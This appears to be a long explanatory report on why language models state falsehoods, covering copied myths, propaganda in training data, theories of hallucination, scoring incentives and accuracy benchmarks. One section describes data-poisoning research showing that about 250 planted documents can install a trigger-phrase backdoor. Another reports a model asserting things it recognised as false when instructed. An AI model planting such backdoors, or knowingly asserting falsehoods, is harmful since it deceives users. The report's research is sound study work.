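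### TruthfulQA and the larger models that did worse

The training penalty explains how a common myth gets from a corpus into an answer. Suppose that 70% of the pages that describe what happens after you break a mirror say you will have seven years of bad luck. If the model gives that ending probability *p*, its average penalty is −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = 0.7. The model that fits the text best therefore gives the superstition a probability equal to its share of the pages. If the software then always picks the most likely ending, the user gets the superstition every time.

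Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to test whether models repeat falsehoods from their training data. They wrote questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, tested them on GPT-3, and discarded those it reliably got right, which left 437. They used what they learned to write another 380, which they did not test beforehand. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help.

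The best model, GPT-3 with instructions that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A single human participant, who had internet access and about two minutes per question, answered 94% of 250 questions truthfully. The gap was wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the participant. The researchers chose many of the questions because GPT-3 had answered them wrongly, so the model's results don't show how often it would be wrong in everyday use.

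Surprisingly, larger models were less truthful. In GPT-Neo/J, an open family of models similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer to a question about a smashed mirror was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. Small models scored well partly because their answers contained little information, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, which didn't allow vague answers.

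Two results suggest that the larger models had learned the misconceptions themselves and were not just confused by oddly worded questions. First, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those versions, as they do on most tests. Second, rephrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores.

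The finding that larger models are less truthful came from base models of around 2021, which no agency would give its staff, and it has not held for the models people now use. Lin and colleagues expected further training to improve truthfulness more than added size would, and the newer models in their own appendix already did better, though still well below the human score. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 straight from pre-training was only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5, and that training on human preferences then improved it a great deal. The training data usually contains the true answer too, on pages by doctors and debunkers, and further training can teach a model to answer as those pages do.

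Certifying a current model on TruthfulQA would be a mistake, though. The questions and answers have been online for five years, so a model may have memorised them. Dodge and colleagues found between 2% and 25% of the expected answers to several other text-generation tests word for word in the training dataset C4. Lin and colleagues also warn that a good score on general knowledge does not imply truthfulness in a specialised field.

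### How little text it takes to change a model

An adversary can also deliberately plant text for a model to learn. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model misbehave when it met a particular trigger phrase, at every model size they tested. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on as many as 260 billion tokens. Researchers had assumed for years that an adversary would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the safest.

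In the main experiments, the misbehaving models produced gibberish, which is easy to measure and unlikely to mislead a reader. The researchers placed the documents directly in the training data, so they did not measure how many a real crawler would collect and its filters would keep. The largest Olmo 3 model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the largest model in the study.

The result also probably doesn't extend to false claims about widely covered subjects. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so nothing contradicts the planted documents, however large the corpus grows. A false claim about the war in Ukraine, by contrast, competes with hundreds of thousands of other pages on the same subject. If a model reflects claims in proportion to how often they appear in its training data, 250 pages should barely change its answers about the war. They might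 change its answers about an obscure regiment or a minor official, because few other pages cover them.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* that came closer to ordinary hallucination, researchers replaced a small part of a training corpus with medical misinformation and found that the resulting models produced more harmful medical claims. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such attacks, gives the amount as 0.001% of training tokens. That would be about 60 million tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, and Souly and colleagues call into question whether the percentage or the count is the relevant quantity. The models were also small by commercial standards. The more worrying result for a buyer is that the corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical tests, so an agency relying on those tests would not have noticed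 the corruption. Checking the models' statements against a database of medical facts caught about nine in ten of the harmful ones.

Text can also change a model's slant without stating anything plainly false. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an older open model, on articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of the model's answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. Some of the effect carried over to other languages. The articles probably had more influence concentrated at the end of training than they would have had scattered through trillions of tokens.

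All these effects come from training. The models had no access to the web when they answered.

### The Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected contamination is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state propaganda in dozens of languages. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model whose developers tried to keep such material out. Few people read the sites, and the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, concluded that the articles were intended for AI models. The practice became known as "LLM grooming".

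In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Critics objected that NewsGuard had chosen claims the network was known to push, and that some of its questions presumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to write it up as news. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published their own test of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They found that about 5% of answers repeated false claims. About 8% referred to the network's sites, mostly on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers called these gaps "data voids" and thought they explained the results better than grooming did.

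Both rates can be right, because the questions differed. A staff officer who asks a neutral question about a well-reported event is in the situation Alyukov and colleagues describe. Someone who has already seen the rumour and types it in as a question is closer to NewsGuard's test, and people often ask chatbots about things they have just heard.

Both tests mainly detected chatbots using pages found through live search. When a chatbot links to a Pravda page, it has found that page while answering, and the vendor can block the site the same day. Nobody has shown that the network changed what a commercial model learned in training. Such a change would be harder to detect and much slower to undo. The experiments with planted text make it plausible for obscure subjects, but on subjects that the world's press covers heavily, there are many pages from other sources alongside the network's.

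The data-void explanation also fits Li and colleagues' comparison of Russian and Ukrainian state outlets. The English part of their sample had about 216,000 articles from Russian outlets and about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones, and more than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics contained only Russian claims. Other English-language news fills many of those gaps, but not all.

Blocking known propaganda sites is an unreliable remedy. *SWARM* (2026) tested a blocklist on search results in several languages for questions about Russian narratives. The blocklist caught only 35% of the pages that supported a narrative, and more than half of the pages it flagged did not support one. Of the supporting pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. Having a language model judge each page worked better, but the best model tested, GPT-5.4,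 scored only 0.71 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The models tended to flag any page that discussed a Russian theme, including neutral ones. The developers of TildeOpen used blocklists and also filtered their Russian text by topic, which they believed no one had done before when training an LLM. Such a filter will presumably discard some honest reporting too.

Li and colleagues also tested how retrieving state media affects models' answers. They asked four models 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries involved. Giving the models Wikipedia articles made their English answers agree with Wikipedia more often in seven of eight settings. Giving them state media reduced that agreement in eight of sixteen settings and increased it in two. Answers in different languages differed most when the models were given only English-language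 state media from the country whose language the question was in. The four models, which include GPT-4o and a small Llama 3.1, are now old, and the researchers left newer ones for later work. An agency that lets a model search the open web should still expect its answers to depend partly on who published the pages the search returns.

### State narratives in Chinese models

US officials have worried more about Chinese models, many of which anyone can download and run. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office within NIST, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it also tested. This comparison helps a buyer choose between products, but it doesn't show why the models differ, because the office tested finished models. A finished model's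 answers reflect both the text it was trained on and whatever its developer did afterwards. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek has a legal reason to train its models to give such answers.

The training corpus does contribute to the problem, including in American models. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, another public corpus, closely matched text from state-coordinated media, about 41 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. Li and colleagues found that state media made up only 0.2% of Chinese pages in a different corpus, but they counted pages on the outlets' own websites. Text matching also detects official copy reprinted by Chinese newspapers and portals. A blocklist of state media websites would miss most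 of this material, just as blocklists miss Russian narratives on mainstream sites.

Commercial models show the expected pattern. Nine annotators compared pairs of answers about China's leaders and institutions, without knowing which answer was which, and rated the one given in Chinese as more favourable 75% of the time. Across 37 countries, models gave more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with little press freedom. This last result is a correlation, and those countries differ in other ways. A favourable answer is not necessarily false, but a more favourable account in Chinese than in English is a problem for an analyst whether or not it is false.

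Messing, a co-author of the study, has rerun the audits on current models. Every one still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English, and the new models completed phrases from state media far more accurately than the old ones had. Models have therefore improved on the popular myths in TruthfulQA but not on this problem. Trainers can easily agree that breaking a mirror doesn't bring bad luck, and models can learn from pages where doctors or debunkers correct such myths, whereas the Chinese government has shaped much of the Chinese text about the country's politics.

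DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. The English result suggests a cause besides Chinese web text, since the other models also learned from such text but favour China less when they answer in English. Messing found official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" in DeepSeek's English answers. Deliberate training by the company or a larger share of state text in its corpus would explain this, but outsiders cannot inspect the corpus.

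### How much of the error problem comes from the web

Nobody has measured what share of hallucinations are copied from training data. Alansari and Luqman trace hallucination to six stages of development, from data collection to answering, and data is only one of them. Counting the copied errors would require a searchable copy of the training data, which few models have.

Copying from web pages explains popular misconceptions well, and further training has reduced those. It also explains outdated facts and some of the slant on subjects where one government writes much of the available text. It does not explain the children that ChatGPT invented for General Shanahan, or a regulation number that appears on no page. Most office work involves travel forms, supply records and personnel rules, which are the subject of few myths and no propaganda. As a rough judgement, copied falsehoods are therefore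 probably a minority of the errors there, and outdated rules are the most likely kind. The proportion should be higher in intelligence work, where analysts ask about contested events in languages with few independent sources.

Choosing training text more carefully, as Holliday wanted, would not eliminate invented answers, because a model can invent an answer even when all its training text is true. Defense One's own article acknowledged that a model trained on carefully selected websites might still hallucinate.

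## Why do models invent facts even when their training data are accurate?

In May 2025, researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI, and told it to reply only if it knew. Asked three times, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn. The changing answers suggest that the model made the dates up rather than copying them from its training data.

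Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with this example and offer a mathematical explanation. They argue that pre-training leads models to invent some facts even when the corpus contains no errors, and that developers then grade models in a way that rewards guessing. They revised the paper for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

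### Generating statements and classifying them

Marking statements as valid or invalid should be easier for a model than writing only valid ones, since writing only valid statements already requires separating them from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues turned this intuition into a formula that converts a model's error rate in marking statements into an error rate in writing them.

They imagine a pile of statements. Half are valid ones from the same source as the training corpus, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can sort this pile without further training, because it already gives every text a probability. Texts with a probability above a certain threshold count as valid, and the rest count as errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

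*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where

- *err* is the probability that a text the model generates is an error;
- *m* is the share of the pile that the model marks wrongly;
- |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid texts and of plausible errors, and the threshold is 1/|*E*|;
- *δ* is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the source.

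The proof covers both ways of marking a text wrongly. Suppose an error lands above the threshold. The model then generates it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the pile, so it adds at least twice as much to *err* as to *m*. Now suppose that valid texts making up 30% of the source land below the threshold. If *δ* is zero, 30% of what the model generates must also come from below the threshold. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|. That share is tiny when errors far outnumber valid texts, and the rest of the 30% must be errors.

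Birthdays show how close the formula's minimum can be to the actual error rate. If the corpus lacks a person's birthday, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it marks every date as an error, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the pile, which makes *m* ½. No date lies above the threshold, so *δ* is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and a model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%. By contrast, a model easily tells "Greetings" from "Greatings", so for spelling *m* is close to zero and the formula predicts no minimum error rate. Models do rarely misspell words.

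The argument depends on *δ* being small. Kalai and colleagues treat *δ* as a weak measure of calibration, although it concerns how often a model generates certain texts, not whether its stated confidence is right. Pre-training tends to shrink *δ*. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too little total probability, scaling up their probabilities would lower the −log *p* penalty, and training would normally make this simple improvement. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

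Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors and that users ask the same sorts of questions that appear in it. They expect real models to do worse than the minimum because these assumptions make the model's task easier and are not true in practice. They do not assume that the model predicts one word at a time or that it is a neural network.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the corpus would not fix the problem, because the theorem still holds when they are included. People write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, so a model that imitates them will say it about as often as they do, but not necessarily on the questions it cannot answer.

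### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, to estimate how many invented facts to expect. The later work extends this estimate to cover questions and abstentions.

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. The singleton rate is then 20%. If we remove one of the 10,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text does not contain that person's birthday. A new question from the same source is in almost the same position, so there is about a 20% chance that the corpus lacks the answer. A calibrated model that gives a date anyway will nearly always be wrong in those cases, so it should err on roughly a fifth of birthday questions.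 Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

The 2,000 singletons indicate only how many other birthdays are missing from the corpus. The model may have memorised all the singletons, so it will not necessarily get them wrong.

The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With at least 99% probability,

*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

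where *sr* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 10,000 examples, the term containing *N* comes to 0.90, so the formula guarantees nothing and the figure of a fifth is only an illustration. With 100 million examples, the same term is about 0.015. A singleton rate of 20% then guarantees an error rate of at least 18% for a perfectly calibrated model.

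The theorem fits some familiar observations. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the corpus. Obituaries and the minutes of town meetings are full of facts that appear only once, and so are government files, where a delivery date or a contract number may be in a single document. If the theory is right, a model trained from scratch on accurate Defense Department records, as Maynard Holliday proposed in 2023, would have had many of these singletons in its training data and would have tended to invent plausible contract numbers.

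The singleton rate explains some other errors less well. Scholars list their articles on personal pages, CVs and publishers' sites, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, meaning one that represents the facts badly even though the corpus repeats them. A plain database of titles would do better. A poor model also explains why DeepSeek-V3, which processes tokens rather than letters, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A related model, R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Invented regulation numbers may have the same cause, since governments usually publish a regulation in more than one place.

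Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations where they controlled how often each fact appeared. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. They then made 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, count for more than the rest. This made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate, which is the trade-off the theorem implies. The result supports the mechanism, but with a corpus of only about 5,000 examples, it doesn't give a hallucination rate for commercial models.

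### How often a fact must appear

A fact can appear several times in the training data and still be hard for a model to recall. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to thousands of trivia questions in several public corpora. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. These counts overstate how often the answer appears, because only a third of the documents in a sample the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question.

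People who could consult the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. To test for a causal link between relevant documents and accuracy, the researchers trained a smaller model on C4, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained it again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model had mostly failed them too.

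Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement with size was slow. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model might need around a quadrillion weights to do well on them. More web text would not help much either, since the corpora they compared covered much the same facts. They thought retrieval was more promising, as it worked well when the system found a relevant document.

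BLOOM is an old model that no agency would choose now, but the pattern persists in newer models. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, concludes that larger models perform better on average but still fail on rare, specialised and recent facts. A general-purpose model will therefore usually answer questions about a cabinet minister more accurately than questions about the deputy head of a regional office, even if both have accurate official biographies. The two retired generals who looked themselves up in 2023 were closer in prominence to the deputy head.

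### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is unavoidable only for base models, despite what the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it uses only a calculator and a fixed list of questions with their answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. According to the theorem, such a system must have a large *δ*, but they see no harm in that, because further training can and should shift probability from guesses to abstentions. A model trained this way could still state confidence levels that match how often it is right.

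Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a model cannot escape hallucination just by giving up calibration. The deciding factor in their analysis is "innovation", the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. A model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, and a larger corpus alone cannot prevent this.

Their proof keeps an assumption from Kalai and Vempala's original framework, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but it fits poorly with arithmetic, where a model can work out a product that appears on no web page, or with a logistics question whose answer follows from two known figures. The result therefore gives good reason to distrust new isolated facts from a model, but much less reason to distrust its inferences.

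Another argument, from mathematics, goes back to Alan Turing and Alonzo Church in the 1930s. Some families of yes-or-no questions are undecidable, meaning that no program answers all of them correctly, so a system that must answer yes or no every time will sometimes be wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers what happens when the system may abstain. It can then avoid every error by never answering, so the limit is on how many questions it can answer. For example, no program can say yes to every provable statement of arithmetic and no to every refutable one without ever making a mistake. Imamura adds that this gives no estimate of how often real models err. Questions about travel allowances are not undecidable, so this argument does not explain why a model gets one wrong.

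*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless holds that such limits, together with flawed data, guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. OpenAI has the better mathematical case. The proofs rule out a model that answers everything and is never wrong, but an office does not need such a model. However, the proofs do not show that anyone knows how to build a general-purpose model that abstains whenever it should.

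### Features for known and unknown names

A model needs some internal sign of missing information to abstain at the right times. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, by tracing its features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. A group of features that leads to "I don't know" was active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppressed it. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026), this suppression can wrongly occur when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, and the model then makes up an answer.

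Claude normally declined to say what sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, played. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, it said he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the answer.

If other models work similarly, a half-familiar subject is more dangerous than a completely obscure one. ChatGPT's mistakes about General Shanahan would fit this pattern, since it got the outline of his career right but many details wrong. However, nobody examined that model's features, and Anthropic's finding comes from one model that the company has since replaced several times.

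### Why further training leaves the guesses in

Developers use methods that reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think the way the field scores its tests slows progress.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. A guess never scores lower than an abstention, and it scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right.

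Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has another model mark replies out of ten. Under its instructions, a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while one that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

Two OpenAI models show how much a single accuracy score can hide. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the results were:

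| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess whenever it was unsure, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so the model had been right to withhold most of them.

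Reinforcement learning can create the same incentive. A program that grades a model's attempts commonly gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Human graders may not remove it. Imamura cites experiments in which many users preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance.

The evidence that test scores cause hallucination is still indirect. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises the score, but they do not measure how far scores influence what developers build. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it often declined to answer, so a company can evidently accept a lower accuracy score. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model that searches and finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

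### Scoring with a confidence target

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. An examiner chooses a confidence target *t* and tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

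If a model is 60% confident in an answer, giving it is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. Abstaining is worth zero, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence the answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and the model should give it. The break-even point is exactly 75%. Average scores for other penalties follow in the same way:

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (target 50%) | Penalty 3 (target 75%) | Penalty 9 (target 90%) |
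|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Several national exams have penalised wrong answers, so the idea is old, but telling the model what the penalty is is new. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't reliably match the level of caution the examiner wants, and no single level suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift.

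In February 2026 they tried this on four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating the rule helped without any new training. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score on SimpleQA was 0.02 when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had replied "I don't know" to every question.

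The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models (GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer judging by accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the safeguard raised the score at every penalty above zero. The researchers also report a gain at zero, but they used a different procedure there, which picked the better of the two answers, so that result is weak evidence about abstaining.

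Training a model to follow a stated confidence target has proved difficult. When Wu and colleagues tried it earlier, their model hallucinated at much the same rate whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the training algorithm, which has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 9. The division cancels the penalty unless the group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

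He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the very large rewards that high targets produce. With these changes, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions their 4-billion-weight model declined from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%. This is real progress over the earlier attempt, but a user who asked for 90% would have received no answer to about half the questions, and about one in five of the answers given would still have been wrong.

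Other groups are working on related methods. *CalibraRL* (2026), which covers systems that use retrieval, penalises a wrong answer more heavily when the model was confident in it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines how this sort of training can collapse. If a model always abstains, for instance, all its replies earn the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

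Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring replies as right, wrong or abstaining is crude. A reply can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, and a long biography with one wrong date is better than one that is wrong throughout. They also note that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question. An agency could put one in its system's standing instructions, but it would have to choose a number for each kind of work. A model that misses its target by nine points on test questions may also miss by more on the agency's own questions.

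## How often do current models get facts wrong, and do supplied documents help?

In November 2025, Google's new model Gemini 3 Pro gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions on a test whose makers had picked the questions for their difficulty. Its reported "hallucination rate" was 88%, which could be misread as the share of all its answers that were false.

The test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A program drafted its 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, including law, health, business and engineering, and removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer from memory, with no search or documents, and are told that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. A second model grades each reply. For a question about the heating value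 of coal coke, to one decimal place in millions of British thermal units per ton, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

The hallucination rate is

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of abstentions. Correct answers do not appear in the formula, so the rate describes only what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. An early leaderboard from Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at 56%, which leaves 44 questions in every 100. Multiplying 44 by 88% gives about 39 wrong answers, and the other five were partial answers or abstentions. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* gave readers the necessary warning about a sister model with a rate of 91%. That model got 54% right, so it was wrong about 42 times in 100.

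The rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 25. Its hallucination rate is 50% (25 errors out of the 50 questions it did not get right). If its next version correctly answers 20 of the questions it had declined and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 83% (25 errors out of 30).

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers.

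### Scores in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads its leaderboard with 79% right and a net score of 67, so it gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong. The table below compares it with earlier models. Some figures are calculated from published scores and may be off by a point or two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | "Hallucination rate" |
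|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 39 | 5 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave little more than half as many wrong answers because it abstained more often. Fable 5.2 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Fable 5.1, and the table probably understates the gain because easy questions were removed. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% is still higher than that of Claude 4.1 Opus, a much less reliable model.

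OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranks second in accuracy, behind Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a net score of 44 on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

Google's models have changed most. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of 4%, the lowest on the current leaderboard, so each gets at most about four questions in 100 wrong. But Fable 5.2, at three different settings, has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon can't have scored higher than that, so it answers at most about 66 questions in 100 correctly and leaves at least 30 without a full answer.

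Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If an office thinks a wrong answer should cancel three right ones, as with the 75% confidence target that Kalai and colleagues describe, Fable 5.2's score falls to 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat that if it got at least half the questions right.

A low hallucination rate alone is not a reason to buy a model, because a small model that knows very little can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, would have come fourth of 36 models on net score in 2025.

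Agencies that want to run a model on their own isolated computers need one with weights they can download, and hallucination rates vary widely among these models. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, lists rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, both Chinese, and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The post also says that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2, which is the same misreading again. The two rates have different denominators, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left on which to fail. GLM-5.2 is wrong on at most 28 questions in 100, but we would need both models' accuracies to calculate how many times more often GPT-5.5 is wrong.

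Newer releases do not always do better. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.1, another of its large models, that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score fell slightly. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 more often followed standing instructions to assert things it recognised as false, when it assessed the harm as low. An office that writes careless instructions could therefore get false statements from a model that has the right information.

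Models probably did not get these results by memorising the test. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private, and 86 models scored almost the same on both sets, with an average difference of 0.2 points. But the questions are much harder than most of what office staff ask, so 12 wrong answers in 100 is not an estimate of errors in ordinary work. Rankings also change with the subject. In the 2025 results, models from three companies led in the six fields, and a high score for general ability did not reliably predict a low rate of hallucination.

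### Other tests of factual accuracy

Google researchers built SimpleQA Verified from OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing duplicates and questions with doubtful answers, which left 1,000 short questions. Models answer without search. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which falls closer to the lower of the two. A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions gets 60% on the first measure and 75% on the second, for a score of 67. Guessing on the last 20 and getting four right would lower its score to 64, so the test slightly rewards models for abstaining when they are likely to be wrong. Google reported a score of 72% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had 56% accuracy on AA-Omniscience. The choice of facts to test affects scores as much as about a year of progress in models.

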